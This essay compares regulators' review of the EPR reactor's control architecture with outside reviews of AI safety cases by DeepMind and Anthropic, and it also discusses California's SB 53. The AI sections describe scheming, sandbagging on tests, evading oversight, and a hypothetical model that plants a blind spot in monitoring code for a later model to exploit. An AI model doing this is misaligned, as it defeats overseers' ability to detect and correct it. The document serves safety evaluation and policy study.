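The EPR relied on two families of computer equipment. Teleperm XS ran the main safety system, called the protection system, and also some of the reactor's main controls. Siemens's SPPA-T2000 ran most of the plant's controls, the operators' screens and a backup protection system.

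A software fault in Teleperm XS could therefore upset the reactor through its controls and disable the protection system at the same time. The reactor would then depend on the backup. But the two platforms were closely connected, and they might share a flaw because the same company had originally developed both. HSE set out these concerns in a letter to the companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009).

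HSE also objected that systems less important to safety could send signals to the EPR's protection system, apparently including vetoes, which block an automatic action. Regulators sort equipment into classes by its importance to safety, and Class 1 has to meet the strictest engineering standards. In British practice, a Class 1 system may send signals to a lower-class system but not receive any from it. On the EPR, a fault in equipment built to a lower standard might have stopped the reactor's main protection from acting.

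The control room had no Class 1 manual controls or displays, so the operators had no fully reliable way to intervene. A manual command to shut down the reactor appeared to pass through a Class 3 system.

### A one-in-a-billion claim

EDF and Areva claimed that the protection system would fail on one in 100,000 of the occasions when it was needed, and the backup on one in 10,000. If these failures were independent, the chance of both on the same occasion would be

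10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. But suppose that one in a hundred of the protection system's failures had a cause that also disabled the backup. The chance of losing both would then be at least

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷,

which is a hundred times higher. The companies' figure depended on an independence that the design did not have.

HSE also thought the separate figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear standards normally allow no claim better than 10⁻⁴ for a computer-based safety system. The backup's figure was at that limit, although as far as HSE knew, nobody had developed SPPA-T2000 to the nuclear standards for protection systems. At Sizewell B, an existing British nuclear power station, the combined claim for a computerised and a non-computerised protection system was 10⁻⁷ for the most frequent faults.

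The companies then recalculated the plant's risk using less ambitious reliability figures. HSE concluded that more credible values would significantly increase the risk estimates, to near or above its Basic Safety Levels. The safety argument for the whole plant therefore depended on a reliability figure that HSE did not find credible.

### An error in the architecture

The fault lay in the architecture, the plan of which system does what and which may send signals to which, so it would have existed even if each computer had worked exactly as designed. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* reports that the contractor who helped with the review criticised the specification of the architecture, including the requirements for connections between systems. The design reflected French practice and standards, and the companies had taken the architecture unchanged from Flamanville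 3, the EPR then under construction in France.

The fault was a missing or weak requirement in the designers' own specification, but a reviewer could identify it as a departure from HSE's principles. HSE could catch the error because it had its own general statement of the requirement and had not written the detailed rules that the designers followed. The functional requirement on external walls could have served the same purpose at Grenfell, but the surveyor there relied on the guidance.

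The reliability claim is a less clear case. The French regulator's advisory group had also set the limit at 10⁻⁴, so the claim for the protection system exceeded guidance in the designers' own country.

### From the first query to approval

Finland's regulator, STUK, first questioned the EPR's control systems in December 2008, according to Nuclear Engineering International. HSE outlined its concerns to the companies at a meeting in Erlangen, Germany, the following month. On 16 April 2009, HSE sent them a formal letter that listed the principles they had not shown the design met and warned that the issue might prevent approval. It wanted a plan by 22 May and a full response by the end of August.

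In its letter, HSE also suggested a remedy, a backup system built from hardware instead of computers. Olkiluoto 3, the EPR under construction in Finland, already had one, so the companies could hardly argue that such a system was impracticable. They sent HSE a revised safety report in June, but the contractor found no significant change to the architecture. Later in 2009, the companies committed to the main changes HSE wanted.

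On 2 November the British, Finnish and French regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They found that the original design did not comply with the independence principle because its control and safety systems were so heavily interconnected. ASN, the French regulator, had also written to EDF that it could not be certain the existing architecture could be shown to be acceptably safe, according to a rough translation by the campaign group WISE. It had asked EDF to start examining alternatives.

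Areva replied that nobody had questioned the EPR's safety and that it was adapting the design to "local standards". This understates the objection, since three countries had invoked the same principle. But no accident has tested the regulators' judgement that the original architecture was unsafe.

The regulators' agreement is also weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be, because HSE had sent ASN a copy of its April letter six months before ASN raised its questions in October. The regulators also compared the EPR's control systems in a working group, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published the group's common position (NEA). This process was closer to pooling the findings of several inspection teams, with the advantage that the reviewers had trained in different countries.

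HSE closed the regulatory issue in November 2010 and moved the unfinished work to a less serious category (World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*), but warned the companies that this work was still very challenging. A year later, ONR gave the EPR interim approval with 31 issues unresolved, six of them on control systems. One was still headed "Absence of adequate C&I architecture" (ONR's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*). ONR closed the last of the 31 on 7 December 2012 and signed the final confirmation six days later.

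### What the companies changed

EDF and Areva agreed that network signals would travel only outwards from the protection system. They added Class 1 displays and manual controls, and a non-computerised backup that uses relatively simple electronics. The backup has four divisions and acts on matching signals from two of them. Operators can also use it through controls wired directly to the switchgear.

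The new backup let the companies claim less for the computers:

| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised backup | none | 10⁻³ |
| All fail together, if independent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The overall figure has not changed, but it now depends much less on the two computer platforms being independent. If SPPA-T2000 failed every time Teleperm XS did, the chance of losing all three systems would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, the same as the figure claimed for Sizewell B. Under the same assumption, the original design would have had a 10⁻⁵ chance of total failure, even using the companies' own figure.

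A claim of 10⁻⁴ is also easier to test. If the protection system really failed once in 10,000 demands, its chance of passing 50,000 realistic tests without a failure would be

(1 − 10⁻⁴)^50,000 ≈ 0.007.

Passing every test would therefore be good evidence that the true failure rate was lower. But a system that failed once in 100,000 demands would pass all 50,000 tests 61 per cent of the time, so passing them could not establish the original claim. ONR reports that the companies agreed to about 50,000 tests in total, of which only some are statistical tests of this kind. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, and the people who write them could overlook the same emergency that the designers did.

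ONR approved a specification for the new backup and a plan for proving the system, and left the detailed design to the later site stage.

### A pipe, an old computer and a subject left out

ONR also challenged EDF and Areva's assumption, in their analysis of internal flooding, that certain pipes more than 50 millimetres wide would leak but not break completely. When the companies repeated the analysis with full breaks, they found several systems whose failure could flood more than one of the safety systems meant to back each other up. They added motorised valves, automatic isolation and better flood detection.

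This was the same type of specification error as the archive floor's, because the original calculation could have been correct for a leak and still have allowed for too little water. To find the error, the reviewer had to question the assumption of a leak.

ONR also noticed that the safety case described an obsolete version of SPPA-T2000, which no future British EPR would use. Boeing's assessment of MCAS also covered an outdated version, but in the EPR's case ONR made the applicant analyse the newer version before approval.

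The companies had wanted to leave "smart devices", such as sensors with built-in software, out of GDA altogether. ONR let them postpone many of the details but insisted on assessing the method, and the companies had to try it on a temperature transmitter and a chart recorder. At Grenfell, the applicant's side had much more control over what the reviewer read.

### Why the regulators found the fault

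HSE could use the independence principle to ask a specific question about every connection in the design. Without that principle, an assessor who disliked the architecture would have had only a personal opinion against the designers' experience.

Applying the principle still required people who understood the design. HSE had control-system specialists and hired a contractor for detailed technical reviews. The contractor used standards and guidance to list the features that any reactor's architecture should have, then looked for them in the EPR. Checklists did poorly in the reading experiments, but this one was specific to the subject and its users were experts. The contractor confirmed concerns that HSE already had, so its review was not a blind test of the method.

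Repeated questions mattered because the safety report seldom showed where to find the evidence for a claim. In Step 3, most comparisons with HSE's principles led to a technical query. Comparison with Olkiluoto 3 then showed that a different architecture was possible.

HSE's power to withhold approval helped more in getting the fault fixed than in finding it. HSE could stop the project, unlike the government's bridge engineer at Quebec, whose superior could overrule him and let the work go ahead. Construction of the British EPRs also had not begun. Areva had a harder task with the EPRs in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*.

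### The AP1000 shield building

Meanwhile, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was reviewing a rival reactor, Westinghouse's AP1000. The NRC had already certified the AP1000, but Westinghouse applied in May 2007 to amend the design, according to Power Magazine. The reactor's shield building, the outer wall around its containment, protects the plant from severe weather, provides a barrier against radiation and supports a large tank of emergency cooling water (World Nuclear News, *More shield work on AP1000*, 2009).

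NRC staff began questioning Westinghouse about the shield building in October 2008. A year later, after reading the company's report on the design method, NRC (2009) told Westinghouse that it would have to modify parts of the building to ensure that it could withstand its design loads. The official in charge of new reactors said in an NRC press release that the company still had to meet "fundamental engineering standards". In February 2010, HSE raised its own regulatory issue about the AP1000's novel construction method, which sandwiches concrete between steel.

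The case is evidence that regulators benefit from specialists, persistent questions and the power to refuse. It is weaker evidence about specification errors, because the NRC mainly objected that Westinghouse had not shown that the building met known requirements. The NRC also expected physical tests, so documents alone could not settle the matter.

Not all the NRC's reviewers agreed that the company had solved the problem. By early December 2010, a staff member had formally dissented from accepting a module for the shield building's wall that was brittle, or liable to break suddenly instead of bending. The NRC's *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* (2010) contains the objection, the staff's response and the dissenter's rebuttal.

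### Is it worth £32 million?

ONR put the cost of its work on the EPR at about £32 million, which EDF and Areva paid. The last phase cost £7.5 million, including £1.1 million for outside contractors. Over nearly five and a half years, the reviewers examined more than 4,000 documents, asked more than 1,630 formal questions and held about 600 technical meetings.

These figures cover every subject in the review, not only the control systems, but exclude what the companies spent on answering the questions and redesigning the reactor. The review ended with 82 design changes, though not all were the regulators' idea. EDF and Areva had identified 12 earlier, and others came from experience with other EPRs or lessons from the 2011 Fukushima accident.

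Critics think this kind of scrutiny costs too much. The UK government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations, partly because of complex and excessively cautious regulation. In the United States, the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors.

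The fee is small for a project that costs billions. The critics' argument about time and redesign is stronger, because every change needs further engineering, and a manufacturer that has to adapt a reactor for each country loses some of the savings from building the same one repeatedly. The three regulators who objected to the EPR expected similar but not necessarily identical solutions in their countries.

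An 18-month limit starting in July 2007 would have expired in January 2009, the month of the Erlangen meeting. HSE would have known about the fault, but EDF and Areva would not yet have agreed to a remedy, so HSE would have had to refuse the design or approve it on a promise to fix the fault. The comparison is a little unfair to the American limit, because the EPR submission in Step 2 mainly described a concept, and an applicant facing a deadline could wait and submit a more complete design.

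No British EPR is operating yet, so nobody can say what faults the £32 million review missed. HSE found the main problems with the control systems quickly, in an initial assessment at the start of Step 3, but the companies and regulators then took more than three years to agree on a better architecture and on how to prove that it would work. A regulator under pressure to save time should therefore be reluctant to cut early reading by specialists. It could try to save time by asking for the architecture first, before the applicant has produced thousands of documents that depend on it.

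## Outside reviews of AI safety cases at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The specialists who assessed the EPR could question its designers for years and refuse the design, but outside reviewers of AI companies' safety arguments work for weeks or months, mostly on what the developer chooses to show them, and can't stop a release. Two reviews from 2026 describe this work in detail. One examined Google DeepMind's argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme (covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend) well enough to cause severe harm. The other examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

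Neither review was a regulator's decision. No one has a list of the real faults in either document, so no one can score these reviewers the way the software researchers scored their student readers.

### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in 2025 with the tests it relies on. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe its two branches:

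1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either that stealth or sufficient situational awareness.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the setting it is running in.

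The first branch states which abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and the second verifies that the model lacks at least one of them. If both statements are true, the model can't cause severe harm. The first branch works as a specification, so if it overlooked a route to harm, that would be a specification error, and better tests of stealth would not reveal it.

DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own threat modelling (working out how a model might do damage). It supported the second with tests on simplified tasks that stand in for the real situation. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument's structure, its tests and some of its own defeaters. They could not have reviewed the argument without this openness.

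### Six reviewers, one day a week

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Together they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

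The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with John Rushby, in which a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed doubts. Two of them then took one branch of the case each, tested every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also modelled the system, brainstormed ways it could cause harm, weighed the test results and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

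The reviewers credit the method with helping them find problems, but their own account gives some reason to doubt this. They had already listed many of their later findings at the first reading, and the people with more experience of AI and safety work found problems more readily. The method may have helped even at the first reading, since they had studied it the week before, but no second team read without it for comparison. The review is stronger evidence that experienced readers can find many problems quickly than that they need this method to do so.

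The first lists were also useful at the end, when the team went back to them and found several significant points that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth where monitoring is ineffective. The professional teams at Lucent lost some faults between private reading and the joint report, and this team might have lost these points too if it had kept only the agreed findings.

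### Severe harm to whom, from what system?

The safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues replied that a reviewer can't assess a safety claim without knowing what it covers. They drew on a New York law and a British government risk scale to define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

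The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the claim was about. Companies rarely use a language model by itself. They add memory, access to tools, permissions, monitors, software that breaks a job into steps, and people who approve the work. The reviewers modeled such a system as eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. Those tests could miss abilities that the whole system has but the language model lacks. For example, instructions that describe the workplace, or memory that lasts between sessions, could give the system situational awareness that never appears in a short test.

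The claim applied to "internal deployment", which might mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that controls Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake by the same model could do far more damage if all of Google used it. The claim was also worded more strongly in the diagram of the argument, where the model "could not" cause severe harm at all, than in the abstract, where the models were "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming.

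DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors over about four months, but specified no measurable sign that would show it had expired. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers want models to plan well and understand their surroundings, because these abilities make them more useful. The developer would therefore be working to remove the limitation that its safety case relied on, whereas the Nimrod's hot-air duct became more dangerous when engineers found a new use for it.

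Most of these faults are gaps like the one in the archive floor drawing, which gave only a room number. Finding them takes careful reading more than AI expertise, and the developer could fill many of them with a few sentences.

The reviewers couldn't determine whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. DeepMind cited the safety case in the model's published description, but its later safety framework called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision. By that standard, the missing list of hazards and the missing targets for acceptable risk are grave omissions, though a research paper might reasonably leave them out.

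The reviewers spent part of their four person-months building a system model and a hazard analysis that DeepMind may already have had. A regulator could have found out by asking. The team says that with closer contact it might have rejected the case early and requested the missing information.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The most debatable finding concerns stealth. DeepMind's premise was that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of assertion.

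They offered two counterexamples in which nobody had needed exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million unintended orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

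The reviewers' definition of severe harm sets a threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that, so only the CrowdStrike incident qualifies. Perhaps neither incident meets DeepMind's vaguer description. The safety case never defined the term, so DeepMind and the reviewers could disagree about both incidents indefinitely.

Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with a model that causes harm on purpose. DeepMind's premise doesn't mention intent, so the CrowdStrike incident refutes it as worded. But the argument needs only the narrower premise that people who try to cause severe harm will fail unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it.

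The accidents are still relevant to that narrower premise. The checks that CrowdStrike's update passed would presumably have let through an identical file from a saboteur. Identifying the saboteur afterwards would not have helped, because most of the damage would already have been done.

However, an accident shows only that one bad change got through. A saboteur has to know in advance which change will get through and what it will do. If a company makes 100,000 changes and one causes a disaster, it doesn't follow that an employee could have chosen that one. A saboteur who has to make several attempts also risks exposure each time. With a 20 per cent risk per attempt, the chance of staying hidden through ten attempts is

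0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

Stealth lowers that risk, but a failed attempt may look like an ordinary bug, in which case the saboteur doesn't need much stealth to try again. The accidents therefore refute the premise as DeepMind wrote it and weaken the narrower version, but they don't show how much skill deliberate sabotage requires. A better counterexample would be an employee who deliberately caused such damage with little skill at concealment.

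Barrett and colleagues make a stronger argument in a hypothetical scenario about deliberate harm. A model that writes code for Google's own monitoring tools might add a small blind spot, such as a search pattern that skips certain files. Human reviewers might miss it because the model produces more code than they can check carefully, and a later model could exploit it. Barrett and colleagues think a model that did this would generally not need stealth but would probably need situational awareness. They rated the scenario's plausibility low to moderate.

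So DeepMind's conclusion could hold without the premise about stealth. If every route to deliberate harm required situational awareness and Gemini lacked it, the model would still pose no scheming risk. The argument would then depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness.

### How much the tests prove

A test result supports a claim if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that a model without dangerous stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a model with dangerous stealth would fail them 60 per cent of the time, because the tests don't give it a good opportunity to use that ability. A failure is then only

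0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one. A reader who began with even odds should end up about 61 per cent confident that the model is safe. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, would bring the two percentages closer together and make the result less informative.

Two of the reviewers applied this reasoning to DeepMind's tests. They graded the evidence in words because any probabilities would have been highly subjective. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these tasks, but weak support to the claim that mattered, that the model lacked dangerous stealth or basic situational awareness in real use. The two reviewers found the exercise useful for thinking but its output of little direct use.

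The counter-case about testing goes further, arguing that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes. This may be right, but the more immediate problem is that DeepMind stated no acceptable level of risk, so neither it nor a reviewer can say how many tests would be enough. ONR could judge how much 50,000 tests would show about the EPR because the designers had claimed a failure rate.

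### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed about five pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic was concerned that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could exploit their role in that research. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low.

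Anthropic first argued that if Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, it could not automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understood AI research best, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

Standard tests no longer settled even the first step. The model solved an average of about 21 of the 45 problems in the harder part of a software problem set. But it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal research tests. In another, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey.

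Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none of them thought the probability was above 50 per cent, which was its threshold. They thought the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

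According to METR, the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would therefore have reported the same unanimous result whether all 16 employees put the probability at 1 per cent or at 45 per cent. The survey could not support a conclusion of "very low", even if every employee answered honestly and judged the model correctly.

This was a specification error because the threshold was too weak for its purpose, and running the survey perfectly would not have fixed that. Readers of the public report could also see the error, since the report gave the 50 per cent threshold, although the exact answer choices came from the form that Anthropic shared with METR.

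Five of the 16 respondents had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the technical description it published with the model, but not in the risk report's account of the survey. After contacting the five, Anthropic said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

If only dissenters get a follow-up, their number can fall but not rise. The other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, but METR describes no follow-up with them. METR called this a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also criticised the survey's wording. In the title and opening, Anthropic told employees that it would use their answers to decide whether the model needed the stricter "ASL-4" classification,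 and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

### The missing answer

METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 employees had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not said.

This was an execution error, since the published summary didn't match Anthropic's own records. Readers could have compared the two publications and asked why the number of dissenters went from five to none, but they couldn't have found the error from the public documents without Anthropic's answer.

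The miscount made little difference to the strength of the survey. Suppose the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, which they were not. If 17 per cent of all staff would have dissented, the chance of finding no dissenter among 16 people would be

0.83^16 ≈ 0.05.

With 15 answers, an 18 per cent share of dissenters gives the same 5 per cent chance. The missing answer widened the uncertainty by about one percentage point, while the choice of answers meant the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent. The miscount mattered more for trust, because outsiders have to rely on a company's summary when they can't see the survey.

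### Acceleration without full automation

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. Research might then advance much faster and create the dangers that worried Anthropic, even though no model had fully replaced a researcher.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes 90 per cent of a project's work almost instantaneous and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed. The project would go

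1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

times as fast, even though a tenth of the work still needed people.

A reader could have found this gap by comparing passages within the same section. Near the end of the section, Anthropic quoted a threshold it recommends for the industry, which covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. It concluded from the preceding analysis that its models did not meet this threshold, but that analysis mostly concerned full automation, which is only part of what the threshold covers.

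Anthropic presented some evidence about acceleration. Its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that models had been improving at a relatively steady exponential rate. The surveyed employees estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. To argue that a doubling was not dramatic, Anthropic would have had to specify what would count as dramatic.

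The employees' estimates may also have been too high. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This doesn't contradict the employees' estimates, because a programmer can work twice as fast without doubling the pace of a whole company's research. But after its own trials with software developers, METR already doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

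METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an early proxy. It thought Anthropic was probably right that the danger would appear first in AI research, but Anthropic had not compared AI research with fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

### What the revision removed

METR wrote two reviews, one of the report as published and one of the version it expected after Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. METR called the miscount a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence in the first review, but had no remaining issues with the presentation in the second. The last column of the table gives suggestions for fixing each issue.

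| Issue | METR's grade | In updated review? | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counted as a no | Significant | No | Correct a sentence |
| Report omitted the word "modest" when describing assumed software improvements | Minor | No | Add a word |
| Lowest answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Yes | New survey |
| Employees may misjudge AI's abilities | Significant | Yes | Other evidence |
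| No case for AI research as an early proxy | Significant | Yes | New argument |
| Acceleration without full automation ignored | Significant | Yes | New argument and evidence |
| Only dissenters contacted again | Minor | Yes | New survey |
| Wording may have encouraged low estimates | Minor | Yes | New survey |
| Only 16 respondents | Minor | Yes | New survey |

The expected revision removed two of the nine issues, both errors in describing the survey. The weak threshold and the gaps in the argument remained. This is understandable, since correcting a description is quicker than repeating a survey. METR recommended that the next survey use neutral wording, ask more people, and either include an answer such as "under 1%" or accept any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures of research progress, such as the efficiency of new algorithms, so that Anthropic would depend less on employees'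 opinions.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

That was reasonable, but a reviewer who had to decide before release would not have had those months of use. The outside evidence also affected the grades. METR reserved "critical" for faults that made it disagree with the conclusion, and said it might have graded some of these faults "critical" without outside evidence. A reader who looks only at the grades will therefore think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

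Of the four outcomes of a review, the miscount comes closest to the one in which a reviewer notices a fault and the applicant corrects it. The other faults had the same outcome as Douglas's objection at Quebec, because a reviewer noticed them and nothing stopped as a result. The model was already in use, and METR could do no more than publish its criticism, which required Anthropic's permission.

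### Access, timetable and veto

METR officially began its reviews on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement included an internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results of monitoring for faster AI research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished reviews on 27 April.

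Anthropic's report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Within seven weeks there was a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to add a note that neither the report nor METR's review applied to it.

A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication. Anthropic published the review without redactions. It had also allowed METR to tell people that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. But a developer with a veto can publish mild reviews and suppress harsh ones, which makes published reviews a poor guide to how safety arguments usually fare. METR wants future agreements to let developers make redactions but not veto publication. DeepMind's reviewers worked from published documents, so DeepMind had no comparable control over their material, but they saw far less than METR did.

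An earlier review, METR (2025), examined Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had rated this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR could also interview key employees for this work and read an unredacted draft review by an internal team whose job was to test the company's safety arguments.

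In March, METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again in two versions, one for the report of 11 February and one for a revision received on 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR also checked Anthropic's redactions against the full text. In the review of automated research, it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence, although the section relied heavily on unpublished material.

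### A hazard outside the review

The February report contained another serious omission, in the part on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. Anthropic uses filters to block answers that could help someone make such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

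In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An outside reader would not have found this fault in the papers, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that might have exposed it. A reviewer could have asked whether the filters covered every way of using the models, much as HSE asked about every connection in the EPR. Somebody at Anthropic would then have had to check the systems, because the people who wrote the report didn't know the answer.

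Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August report with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes the model produced a review with three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Despite the model's broad access, its review could not replace an independent check because Anthropic made the model. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic has the power to demand an outside review of these reports but had not used it, according to The Next Web.

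### No answers to score against

The omission in the weapons section is the closest thing to a known answer for the February report, but it is no evidence of how accurate METR was on the part it read. The absence of a catastrophe is little evidence either, since even a 20 per cent yearly risk would leave an 80 per cent chance of a year without one.

False alarms are just as hard to count. Barrett and colleagues were looking for reasons to reject DeepMind's case, so they were likely to find some, and their project was partly meant to investigate whether outside review was valuable. Knight Capital shows that a careful team can include an example that fails its own definition. That doesn't undermine the reviewers' points about the undefined system or the unclear deployment, which any reader can check against DeepMind's text. Their doubts about hidden abilities are much harder to confirm, because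 that would take a better test of those abilities than anybody has.

### Greenblatt's doubts about safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI developers should use safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

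Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers in other industries are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout a project and build the safety case from it. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to AI safety cases written late in a project, which they also criticise. Engineers do test aircraft engines before use, for example by simulating collisions with birds, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. On this view, Greenblatt is repeating the old complaint about "paper safety", and the remedy is better safety cases.

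METR's review gives each side some support. METR could identify the missing scenario because Anthropic had written down its argument, including the step from full automation to overall risk. If Anthropic had published only its test scores and the survey, readers would have found it harder to see what the company thought they proved. But a clear argument could not make up for a survey with such a coarse scale, and METR reached its own conclusion from evidence that was not in the report, which fits Greenblatt's priorities.

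The reply also defends a practice that AI developers have mostly not adopted. Barrett and colleagues similarly argued in one of their counter-cases that a developer must show how it builds and manages its systems as well as how the finished model performs. A company could accept that in principle and still write its safety case in the last weeks before a release. One sign that it had done more would be if it changed the model or its safeguards because of something the safety case's writers found. The EPR's designers changed the reactor's architecture during its review, while the revisions METR expected from Anthropic were a corrected survey result and a wording change involving "modest".

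## What AI laws give regulators to read, and who reads it

DeepMind and Anthropic chose to publish the arguments that outsiders reviewed, but California now requires the largest developers to publish some of the same material. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Developers must write down how they manage catastrophic risks, but no official has to approve a model before its release.

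### Four documents under SB 53

The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

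A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

| Document | Who receives it | When | What officials must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public, on the developer's website | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Nothing specified |
| Transparency report on a model | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at release | Nothing specified |
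| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Keep it secure |
| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Review it |

The Office of Emergency Services is the state agency that coordinates the response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The law requires it to review incident reports but does not assign anyone to assess the other three documents.

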